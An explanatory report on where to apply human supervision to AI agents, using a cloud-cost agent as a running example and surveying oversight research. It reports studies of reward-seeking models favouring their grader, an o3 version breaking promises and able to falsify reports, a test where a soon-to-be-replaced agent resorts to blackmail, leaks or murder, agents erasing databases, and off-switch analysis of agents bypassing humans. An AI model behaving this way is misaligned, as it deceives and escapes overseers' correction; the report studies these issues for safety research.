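# Where to place human supervision in advanced AI systems

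## What human supervision is and the stages where it can be applied

Human supervision of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person makes informed judgements about the system and has the power to change what it does. Engineers have studied the problem for decades in aircraft autopilots, industrial robots and nuclear plants, where a machine does the moment-to-moment work and a person watches over it. The problem has become more important with agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's cloud account. A busy agent can take more steps in a day than anyone has time to read. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Because human attention is limited, developers and users have to choose where to apply it. They can examine the goal they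 give the system, the model of the world it relies on, the plans it proposes, the actions it takes, the work it delivers, or the decision to deploy it.

### Information and the power to intervene

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from it. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power), if the person knows that the harm is near and which action would help (epistemic access), if the person can carry the action through (self-control), and if the person wants to (fitting intentions). Someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, lacks causal power. Self-control can fail in a job such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

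A research group that met at a 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, reached a similar view in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, and holds that overseers can intervene only if they understand the situation and have causal influence over it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a stricter test than counting approvals, since an engineer who clicks "approve" on every request without understanding any of them has formal power but makes harm no less likely. Oversight can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) observes that an agent that consults a person after an irreversible step has only notified that person.

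The words "oversight", "control" and "supervision" have confusingly overlapping meanings in both law and research. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes dividing supervision into control and oversight. It defines control as measures taken before or during operation, as part of day-to-day running, to prevent failures. Examples are a sandbox that cuts an agent off from live systems and a rule that a person must approve each payment. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of management and policy. It serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one, and it includes audits, incident reports and legal liability.

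Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the line between control and oversight is not sharp. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, counts as oversight although it comes early, because its findings prevent nothing until someone puts a control in place. A human inspector at the end of a factory line oversees the system from outside if the system is defined as the machines alone, but is one of its controls if it is defined as the whole plant. Their term also covers purely technical limits, like those on a fuel-injection pump that works too fast for anyone to watch, where the human judgement is that of the engineer who set the limits.

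Supervision, whether control or oversight, depends on somebody or something noticing the failure. Where no better measure of its effectiveness exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If an overseer looks at 80 percent of an agent's consequential steps, notices half the errors in them, and undoes three quarters of the errors noticed, supervision corrects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30 percent, of all errors. Looking at every step would raise the figure to 37.5 percent. But if the extra reading tires the overseer and detection falls from 50 to 40 percent, the overseer does more work to correct the same 30 percent.

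### Six points of supervision

A point of supervision is the part of a system's operation that the overseer judges. One example can show all six points. A company rents servers, disks and databases from a cloud provider, and a manager tells an agent to cut the bill by a fifth. The agent can read usage logs, draw up a plan, and issue commands that resize, move or delete what the company rents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites an agent from the coding platform Replit that erased databases.

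An overseer who supervises the goal judges the specification, which is the written or formal statement of what the system should achieve and must not do. The manager in this case asks the agent to cut the bill by one fifth but forgets to say that the backups must stay. Backups cost money and nobody opens them on an ordinary day, so an agent that follows the instruction literally has good reason to delete them. The backups could therefore be lost even if every later step goes as intended. Zhu and Cai give a more everyday example, the instruction "Handle my travel", which doesn't set a spending limit or say whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

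A system uses its world model to predict the state of the world and how the world would respond to actions. For example, one of the company's servers does nothing for most of the quarter and then closes the accounts in the last week. The agent looks at thirty days of logs and classes the server as idle. A perfect specification of what people wanted would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent was wrong about how the company works.

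The next stage is the plan, the sequence of steps that the agent proposes. The agent intends to move old files to cheaper storage, but its plan deletes the originals before making the copies. Both steps are legitimate, and only their order is wrong. A person has a fair chance of noticing the error when reading the whole plan, and a much smaller chance when shown only a request to delete some old files.

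An action is a single operation, such as one command or one payment. For example, an agent may have a sound plan that names the right disk, but mistype the name in the command and remove a different disk. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch this kind of error, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

A human can review the finished work an agent hands over. Suppose an agent lowers a company's bill by a fifth and summarizes the savings accurately, and the manager accepts the work. Months later, somebody needs a set of customer records and finds that they are gone. The manager could tell from the lower bill that the company was paying for less, but not what it had lost.

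The last point, deployment, is the decision whether to use a system, where, and with what access. Supervision here usually takes the form of a deployment gate, a decision that someone must make before a system gets wider use or more access. The company gave the agent permission to delete, when the task could have begun with permission to read logs and recommend changes. Zhu and Cai argue that an authorisation layer should turn a loose instruction into limits that a machine can enforce, with named resources, permitted operations, and bounds on value and time. Such limits would have blocked the agent's commands in the cases of the forgotten backups, the reversed steps and the mistyped name. The wrong belief about the quiet server could still have led to damage, since the agent might have switched the server off without deleting anything.

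An overseer can judge the system at any of the six points, and the same error can show up at more than one of them. If the agent's plan gives its reasons, someone who knows the accounts department may spot the false belief about the server while reading the plan. The errors an overseer can notice depend on what they can see at the chosen point.

The quality of a reviewer's judgement also depends on what help the reviewer has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, does not rely on human overseers alone for very capable systems, because a system becomes harder to supervise as its abilities exceed the overseer's. It proposes that AI systems assist in the judging, which it calls amplified oversight. With an AI reviewer's help, an engineer may notice two reversed steps that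 looked harmless at first reading. However, the stage at which supervision is applied still determines what is judged, so a reviewer that sees only the plan will miss a name mistyped when the plan is carried out.

### What the overseer judges and when

When to supervise is a separate choice from which of the six points to supervise, even though the points follow the order of a task, from goals to finished work. People can judge the same object while developers train the system, before an action takes effect, while the agent runs, or afterwards.

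During training, human feedback changes the model and so affects every later run. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, before anyone knows its consequences, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. For example, a trainer could mark down a step that deletes data before copying it, or could score only the size of the bill. A manager might examine the same two things, an action or the finished work, in a particular run years later. Shah and colleagues treat training as the first line of defence, which should produce a model with the right aims, and monitoring and access control as the second, which should limit the harm if training has failed.

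Once the system is running, the effect of supervision depends heavily on what happens if the overseer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate and a possible veto a switch. They illustrate the difference with a ten-step scale of automation by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level five, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the human approves. At level six, it informs the human in time to stop it. If the action is deleting a disk and the engineer on duty is asleep, the computer deletes the disk at level six but not at level five. A permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the agent takes it, is a gate.

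Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of timing for supervisors whose approval isn't required before the system acts. Synchronous supervision can stop a decision before it takes effect. Asynchronous supervision reviews decisions afterwards and changes how the system behaves next time. Anticipatory supervision sets bounds in advance and revises them based on what happened. Synchronous supervision can be slow. For example, an agent might queue its deletions overnight so that an engineer can cancel any of them before the queue runs in the morning. One person can also fill several roles. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, may be able to override the route, and may adjust the emergency brake's sensitivity in advance because braking happens too fast for anyone to step in.

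A manager can check a cloud agent's goal before the work starts by reading the specification, during the work by noticing that the agent has begun to redesign the company's network, or afterwards by discovering from the damage that nobody had protected the backups. How long the check can safely wait depends on whether the company can undo the agent's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined intervention points, calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. For example, the manager can wait until Friday's log review to check that a server was resized correctly, but needs to review the deletion of a disk that has no copy before it happens.

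### Older models of people and automation

Two models from research on automation still shape the discussion. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The cloud agent acquires information when it reads the logs, analyses it when it classes a server as idle, decides when it picks what to delete, and acts when it sends the command. A cautious company could let the agent do all the reading but leave every decision about deletion to its staff. The paper recommends choosing the degree of automation mainly by its effects on human performance, which experimenters have since measured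 for the different functions, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

Sheridan's other model describes the human's role in what he called supervisory control, in which a computer runs a continuous process and a human gives it occasional commands and receives occasional reports. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) list his five tasks for the supervisor in *Human control of AI systems*. The supervisor plans what to do and how, teaches or programs the computer to do it, monitors its work to detect failures, intervenes to take over or set a new goal, and learns from the experience. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published a version of the list that adds diagnosing problems as a separate task. The tasks form loops, since the supervisor usually returns to teaching after an intervention and uses the lessons of one job to plan the next.

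The six points match these models only loosely.

| Point of supervision | Closest function in Parasuraman and colleagues | Closest of Sheridan's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | None; the model takes the goal as settled | Planning, teaching |
| World model | Acquiring and analysing information | None directly |
| Plan | Deciding on an action | Planning, though the human makes the plan |
| Action | Carrying the action out | Monitoring, intervening |
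| Finished work | None | Monitoring, learning |
| Deployment | The whole model, as a guide to what to automate | None directly |

The gaps come from the machines of the time. An autopilot did not write its own plan or judge which of a company's servers mattered, so Sheridan's supervisor had no such plans or judgments to review. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tested how well his scheme fits current agents. They watched 19 experienced software developers work on their own projects with coding agents, then had each one draw a diagram of how they supervised. Initial teaching was no longer a separate step from planning, because a plan in plain language already serves as the agent's instructions. Developers still taught the agent by correcting it after something had gone wrong. Many did not monitor continuously, and briefed another agent or watched videos while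 the first one worked. Checking the completed work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, had become a separate stage.

The same researchers then read developers' discussions on Reddit. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 about reviewing completed work, 204 about planning and only 73 about monitoring. These counts are a poor guide to how much time developers spend on each activity, because the researchers chose threads with a lot of such discussion and people may write most about what annoys them. But the counts fit what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who described setting rules before a task, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

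*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drift away from monitoring is unavoidable. It divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and places Sheridan's planning and teaching in the first phase, monitoring and intervening in the second, and learning in the third. Reviewing each action during the second phase would remove the independence for which the company wanted an agent, while looking only at broad patterns would reveal some harms too late. The paper therefore proposes moving supervision to the phases before and after, and fixing in advance the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person. The argument is philosophical and comes without measurements. It is most persuasive for an agent that handles dozens of small items an hour, like the paper's example of an email secretary, and less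 so for the cloud agent, where only a few commands in a run can destroy anything and an engineer could plausibly check them.

Tsamados and colleagues object to treating people as supervisors and AI systems as subordinates. They argue that people who only supervise lose track of the situation, and they cite the American Patriot missile system, which fired on friendly aircraft. The US Army itself reported that Patriot operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. Tsamados and colleagues would rather treat control as something that people and AI systems produce as a team. Even in a team, though, a person has to decide which of the AI system's contributions to check.

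### Safety and competitiveness

Choosing between points of supervision requires a way to compare them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of training advanced systems on four criteria, two about safety and two about competitiveness.

Outer alignment concerns whether people would like the result if a model really pursued the objective its developers train for. The objective of the lowest possible cloud bill would fail this test for the same reason the manager's careless instruction did. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Developers might reward lower bills with every service intact and still end up with a model that aims for a low figure on the dashboard they checked. Reading the specification can reveal a failure of outer alignment but not of inner alignment, since the model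 may be pursuing something else even if the specification is excellent.

Some of the cloud agent's errors fall under neither heading. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" only for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and "mistakes" for harm from a system that did not know what its outputs would lead to. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The loss of the quarter-end server and the mistyped name are both mistakes in this sense. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works against mistakes. A safety comparison still has to count both mistakes and misalignment, because a company that loses its accounting server is harmed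 either way.

Competitiveness is how close a supervised system comes in cost, speed and ability to one built without that supervision. Hubinger divides it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A training method is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. A finished system is competitive if it would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger insists on both safety and competitiveness, noting that doing nothing is quite safe but does not help anyone.

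The costs also fall on different people, because a developer pays for supervision in training once and spreads the expense over all later users, while supervision at run time costs each user something on every run. If the company's monthly bill is $50,000, cutting it by a fifth saves $10,000 a month. If engineers who cost $100 an hour spend 100 hours approving the agent's commands, they use up the first month's saving. That may still be worthwhile for a one-time change, but it isn't if the agent adjusts the servers every month and needs the same 100 hours each time.

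## Supervising the goals an AI system is given

A person who supervises a goal decides what an AI system should try to achieve, and changes that decision if it turns out to be wrong. Developers do this when they train a model, and users do it when they set a task. In the cloud bill example, the manager could have protected the backups with a single sentence when setting the task.

### Ways to set a goal

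Developers can write a reward, a rule that assigns points to events, and train the system to score as many points as possible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple reward to train small agents to navigate mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a chosen object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it, so a short route scored better than a long one. Few real jobs can be described by such a short rule. A reward for the cloud agent might add a point for every dollar saved and subtract a thousand for every hour that a service is down. An agent that deleted the backups would score well, because it would cut storage costs without stopping any service.

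When nobody can write the rule, developers can learn it from human preferences. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, then fit a separate reward model that gives every output a score. In the usual formula, a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A leads by one point, and 95 percent if A leads by three. The developers then train the main system to produce outputs with high scores. People don't have to explain what makes one output better, but they can only judge what they see. If two agents report the same saving and only one has kept the backups, the reports look equally good, and the reward model learns nothing about backups from the comparison.

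Developers of general-purpose models also write specifications in prose, often called constitutions or model specs. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two established ways of training from such a document. In Constitutional AI, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against the document and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. In Deliberative Alignment, the model is given the document and reasons about the sections that apply when it answers. Developers then train it to produce the same reasoning and answer without the document. As the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains, a constitution is an input to training and does not describe how the finished model behaves.

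Users rarely retrain a model, so they set rules for each run. They can tell the agent which data it must keep, which tools it may use and when it must ask a person. These rules are easy to change, but unless separate software enforces them, they depend on how well training has taught the agent to follow instructions.

### The case for supervising the goal

A sentence about backups in the specification applies to every command the agent issues, now or later, whereas an engineer's approval covers only one command. Writing the specification also costs less. If two people at $100 an hour each spend two hours writing and checking it, the company pays $400 once, while 100 hours of approving commands would cost $10,000 every month.

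Supervising the goal also leaves the system free to choose its methods. An engineer who approves individual steps will tend to refuse those that look strange, including some good ones, and training a system on people's approval of each action has a similar drawback. A mathematician, by contrast, can state a theorem without knowing how to prove it, and can accept a computer-checked proof without having thought of the method. Similarly, the company could benefit from an arrangement of servers that none of its engineers would have designed.

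However, a mistake in the goal affects as many runs as a good instruction does. If the specification doesn't say to keep the backups, the system may delete them in any later run. The case for supervising goals therefore depends on three premises: people can state what they want, the system adopts the goal they state, and people can correct mistakes later.

### Whether people can state what they want

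Baum and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete specification. Much of what people want consists of defaults with exceptions, and they often notice an exception only when a case comes up. In one example, the head of a research group lets an email secretary agent decline unimportant meetings. Each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern but never wrote a rule against it.

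A human assistant would probably have learned from training, office habits and conversation that students are important. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't rely on any of these, so the person has to state such commitments explicitly. Learning from preferences would not solve the problem if she compared one refusal at a time, because she would have approved each one. She would have to judge whole weeks of decisions, which takes longer and gives developers far fewer comparisons to learn from.

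Leaving something out of a specification can have measurable effects. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen 3.6-27B, from several versions of a specification. A version that covered only safety, without the chapter on being helpful, reduced misaligned behaviour the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks that required tools fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A version with only the helpfulness chapter did little to stop the model carrying out harmful requests. A version that kept the title of each principle but removed the explanations reduced misaligned behaviour less than the full text did. A list of detailed rules worked about as well as a text that explained the values behind them. People can evidently specify enough to change a model's behaviour a great deal, but they have to remember to include what they would normally take for granted.

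### Whether the system takes up the goal

Inner alignment can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that also earned high reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known case in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but the agent learned to run to the right instead. The reward was correct, but training could not separate the two goals as long as running right led to the coin, because both earned the same points.

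Brown and Young studied how an agent's training history shapes the goal it ends up with. They trained 108 agents in mazes to seek one object, or first one and then another, using objects in three colours and four shapes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects to see which it reached first. The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Object scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted that agent's preference in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the reward had treated both alike.

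Brown and Young found that goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first, even if the second stage never rewarded those features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned much less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a simple model that tracks how the value of each feature changes during training. The agents are tiny compared with a language model, and Brown and Young describe the setting as a toy. Still, the result suggests that when developers try to fix a bad goal with another round of training, the old goal may remain beneath the new one.

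#### Seeking the grader's approval

Reward-seeking is an unintended goal that deserves particular attention because it would lead to high scores in almost any kind of training. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. Ordinary tests can't detect this goal because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

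Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model favoured the grader or users by changing what it believed about their preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote in the style its grader was said to like, the model was favouring the grader. The documents described both parties because, in earlier trials with documents about only one, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained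 to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four.

They then examined four stages of a single OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, while their handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

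The same method produced a larger effect on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. A supervisor who saw only the 9 percent figure would therefore think that the model had learned to value honesty, when much of its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

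The result does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

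Researchers have begun to study which features of training affect the traits a model develops. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that the variety of the training is one such pressure. In this model, enough variety allows reward-seeking reasoning to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

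If real training behaves like the toy model, developers face a problem, because varied training is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation. If developers move the coin to a different place in each level, running right no longer reliably earns reward, so the agent has to learn to find the coin. But an agent that works out what the grader checks can earn reward wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that more varied training may fail to remove reward-seeking, since training has nothing to penalise in a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences.

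#### Training from a written specification

Zhang and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University report more encouraging results. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a specification adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, along with a short list of subjects and possible dangers. The model wrote its own training problems in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent had permission to do something. It also wrote the marking criteria and judged its own answers. For each problem, the researchers sampled 16 answers, discarded those that violated the specification, and trained the model on the best remaining one.

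All the training problems were single exchanges, yet the model improved on tests in which it acted as an agent over many steps. In the Agentic Misalignment test, an email agent that is about to be replaced can resort to blackmail, leaks or murder. The rate of such behaviour fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for a version of Deliberative Alignment that used the same model and specification. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and performance on harmless tasks stayed the same. A written goal can therefore influence a system well outside the situations in its training.

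However, the training depended on more than the specification. When the researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded only agreement with the specification, without criteria for the particular problem, the AgentHarm score rose to 26.7, worse than before training. The improvement also relied heavily on the model reasoning before it acted. Without that reasoning, the rate on Agentic Misalignment went back up from 3.8 to 38.4 percent.

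Zhang and colleagues note that models may recognise when their alignment is being tested. A reward-seeking model that recognised these tests would also score well, so low rates of misbehaviour do not show which goal the model has learned. They also warn that training can reinforce a flawed specification. The risk is larger when one model interprets the specification, writes the problems and marks the answers, because no other model or person checks for misreadings.

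### Whether people can correct a mistake later

Mistakes in the goal would matter less if people could always stop the system and revise it. But a system that is trying to achieve something has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve anything afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a system would leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human is considering an action but is unsure whether the action is good. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

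Suppose the cloud agent is deciding whether to merge two databases. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the merger is worth +10 to the company and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20.

| Choice | Value if the merger is good | Value if the merger is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
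| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | +7 | −6 | 1.8 |

A perfectly rational human allows the merger when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to such a human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is valuable because it carries information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of whether the merger was good, waiting would be worth half the merger's expected value of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

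Deferring to a human is worth less when the human makes mistakes. If the human errs 30 percent of the time, they approve 70 percent of good mergers and 30 percent of bad ones, so the value of deferring falls to 1.8. At an error rate of e, the value is 6 − 14e, which reaches zero when e is 3/7, or about 43 percent. Above that rate, the agent does better to switch itself off than to ask.

A fixed error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of their formula, the human wrongly blocks the good merger 27 percent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one, which matters twice as much, only 12 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4. They also describe a case where deferring makes no sense, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should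 do and the child can't judge its driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

#### A system that has finished learning

The toddler example raises the objection that an agent which defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns more about what people want. Suppose it becomes 90 percent sure that the merger is good. Acting at once is now worth 7, while deferring to the human who errs 30 percent of the time is worth 5.7, so the agent has a reason to bypass the human. With these numbers, acting alone becomes the better choice once the agent is about 82 percent sure. A completely certain system has no reason to prefer deferring even to a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes acting alone better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how a robot that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows that the human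 is irrational, has less incentive to let the human switch it off.

This may be harmless if the system has learned the right goal, but it is dangerous if the system is certain of a wrong one. Training can leave an agent with consistent preferences that nobody intended, as it did with the maze agents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that the human may know facts that the robot does not. The cloud agent might know exactly what the manager values but not know that the company signed a contract yesterday requiring the old database. It then has a reason to ask even though it has nothing left to learn about the goal. But this reason weakens as systems come to know more than their supervisors.

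Designers could also keep the system from ever becoming certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives, which seems reasonable because people's wishes change and new situations arise. Choosing the level is difficult, though, since an agent that remains unsure about everything will keep asking questions and save its owner little time. Better human judgement also helps. If the human in the example erred 10 percent of the time instead of 30, the agent would keep deferring until it was about 95 percent sure.

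These replies help only if the system wants what the human wants, which the game assumes. A reward-seeker might treat the off switch as a threat to its reward rather than as information about what is good. That is a strong reason to keep the power to stop a system outside the system, as developers do when they restrict its access, rather than rely only on its willingness to defer.

### Setting rules in advance and revising them

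Anticipatory oversight, as Baum and colleagues call it, is meant to make goal supervision workable without assuming that people get the goal right the first time. Before an agent starts, a person writes a normative agenda, which sets the conditions under which the agent may act. It covers the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the escalation conditions under which it should hand a decision back to a person.

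The cloud agent's purpose would be to cut the bill by a fifth without losing data or services. It could resize servers but not delete anything that has no copy. If a choice was unclear, it should put reliability before savings on any system that customers use. It would have to stop and ask when it was unsure whether a server was in use, when a case was unlike any it had handled, or when a mistake would be expensive. It would also have to ask if its deletions grew steadily from week to week, because gradual drift can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable. Baum and colleagues want mechanisms outside the agent, such as monitors and access limits, to enforce the escalation conditions. The agent's estimate of whether asking is worthwhile would then matter less than in the off-switch game.

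After the agent finishes, the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The inspection can reveal commitments that the person never knew to write down. For example, the research leader's email agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen colleagues, each time for a good reason. She might have accepted any one of these messages, but together they spread confidential work more widely than she wants. Once she sees the pattern, she can add a stricter rule.

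This works only if she can follow the records and her changes take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues note that a million machine-readable explanations are useless if no human can read them, and that the process breaks down if each revision requires retraining the model. Inspection also makes goal supervision more expensive than it first appeared. If an engineer at $100 an hour spent four hours a week reading the cloud agent's records, the company would pay about $1,600 a month. That is far less than approving every command would cost, but a specification alone would avoid this recurring expense.

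A serious objection is that anticipatory oversight may create only an illusion of control. A company could produce the agendas, inspection reports and lists of revisions to satisfy a regulator while nobody seriously examined what its agents were doing. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal can't rule this out, but they argue that it makes the pretence easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, and an inspector who looks for patterns across many actions is doing more than filing records. The person in charge also has to answer for harm within their role, whether or not they completed the paperwork.

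This reply is only partly convincing, because someone with enough time and access still has to examine the documents closely to recognise the pretence. Baum and colleagues expect a person without good tools and protected time to fail at the task, even if the system is well designed. They also think current agents probably do not meet their requirements. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on those requirements, until it can meet them.

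## Supervising the system's model of the world

A person who supervises an AI system's world model can correct false beliefs, such as the cloud agent's belief that nobody needed the quiet quarter-end server, before the system acts on them. Every later plan can then use the corrected entry. Two managers can also agree that a server runs the payroll even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

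People can supervise a system's model of the world in two ways. They can build the model from parts that they can read and check, and make the system plan with it. Or they can leave the knowledge inside a neural network, where nobody can read it directly, and try to find out what the network has learned.

### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by the software engineer David Dalrymple (davidad), sets out a detailed plan for a readable world model. The plan separates three jobs that a single trained network would normally do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a similar separation, but its world model was not designed to be readable. The name follows *The Open Agency Model*, in which Eric Drexler favors a set of distinct roles over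 one opaque agent. Nate Soares's objection that one of the roles may end up containing the whole alignment problem applies to this plan.

AI services first draft pieces of a formal model from scientific data and human ideas. People review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records who approved each piece and where reviewers disagree. Other AI services search for sequences of events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. In the cloud example, the model might predict that the accounts will still close on time in a quarter when the quiet server stays off, and an accountant would know from this that the model was missing something.

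People then set conditions for what must not happen, again with AI help, in the formal language of the model. Some services look for outcomes that meet the conditions but that people would hate, which shows where the conditions need more work. Next, an AI system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the model. A separate checker has to prove limits on how likely the policy is to break the conditions. Stakeholders review the policy and decide whether to deploy it. The deployed policy hands detailed work to narrow agents with short time limits. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) suggests limits of a week for the main policy and a minute for a narrow agent.

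The model would contain ranges of probability wherever people can't justify a single figure, an approach that davidad takes from a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Reviewers who disagree about a probability then wouldn't have to settle who is right. Suppose the company's reviewers put the chance that anyone will need the quiet server this quarter between 2 and 30 percent, and the company accepts at most a 1 percent chance of failing to close its accounts. Switching the server off would exceed that limit, because the chance of failing could be as high as 30 percent. Suspending the server and restarting it on demand would stay within the limit if one restart in a hundred fails, because the chance is then at most 1 percent of 30 percent, or 0.3 percent.

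The plan depends on several hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and machines can build a purely descriptive model that covers the important processes accurately enough, and that a group of people can understand it as well as scientists understand existing science. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find a list of understandable conditions that would make a catastrophe unlikely if a policy met them, and that some useful policy can meet them. The list doesn't have to describe everything people value. In an example that Kolly and Segerie attribute to davidad, someone who knows nothing about music can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, the cloud company could forbid deleting any file that has no second copy, even if it doesn't know what the files are for.

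A third hypothesis is that a checker can prove such limits for policies complicated enough to be useful. According to davidad, if any of the hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the third hypothesis, since a missing proof is easy to notice. It is less convincing for the first, because a proof may be valid even if the model it relies on omits a danger.

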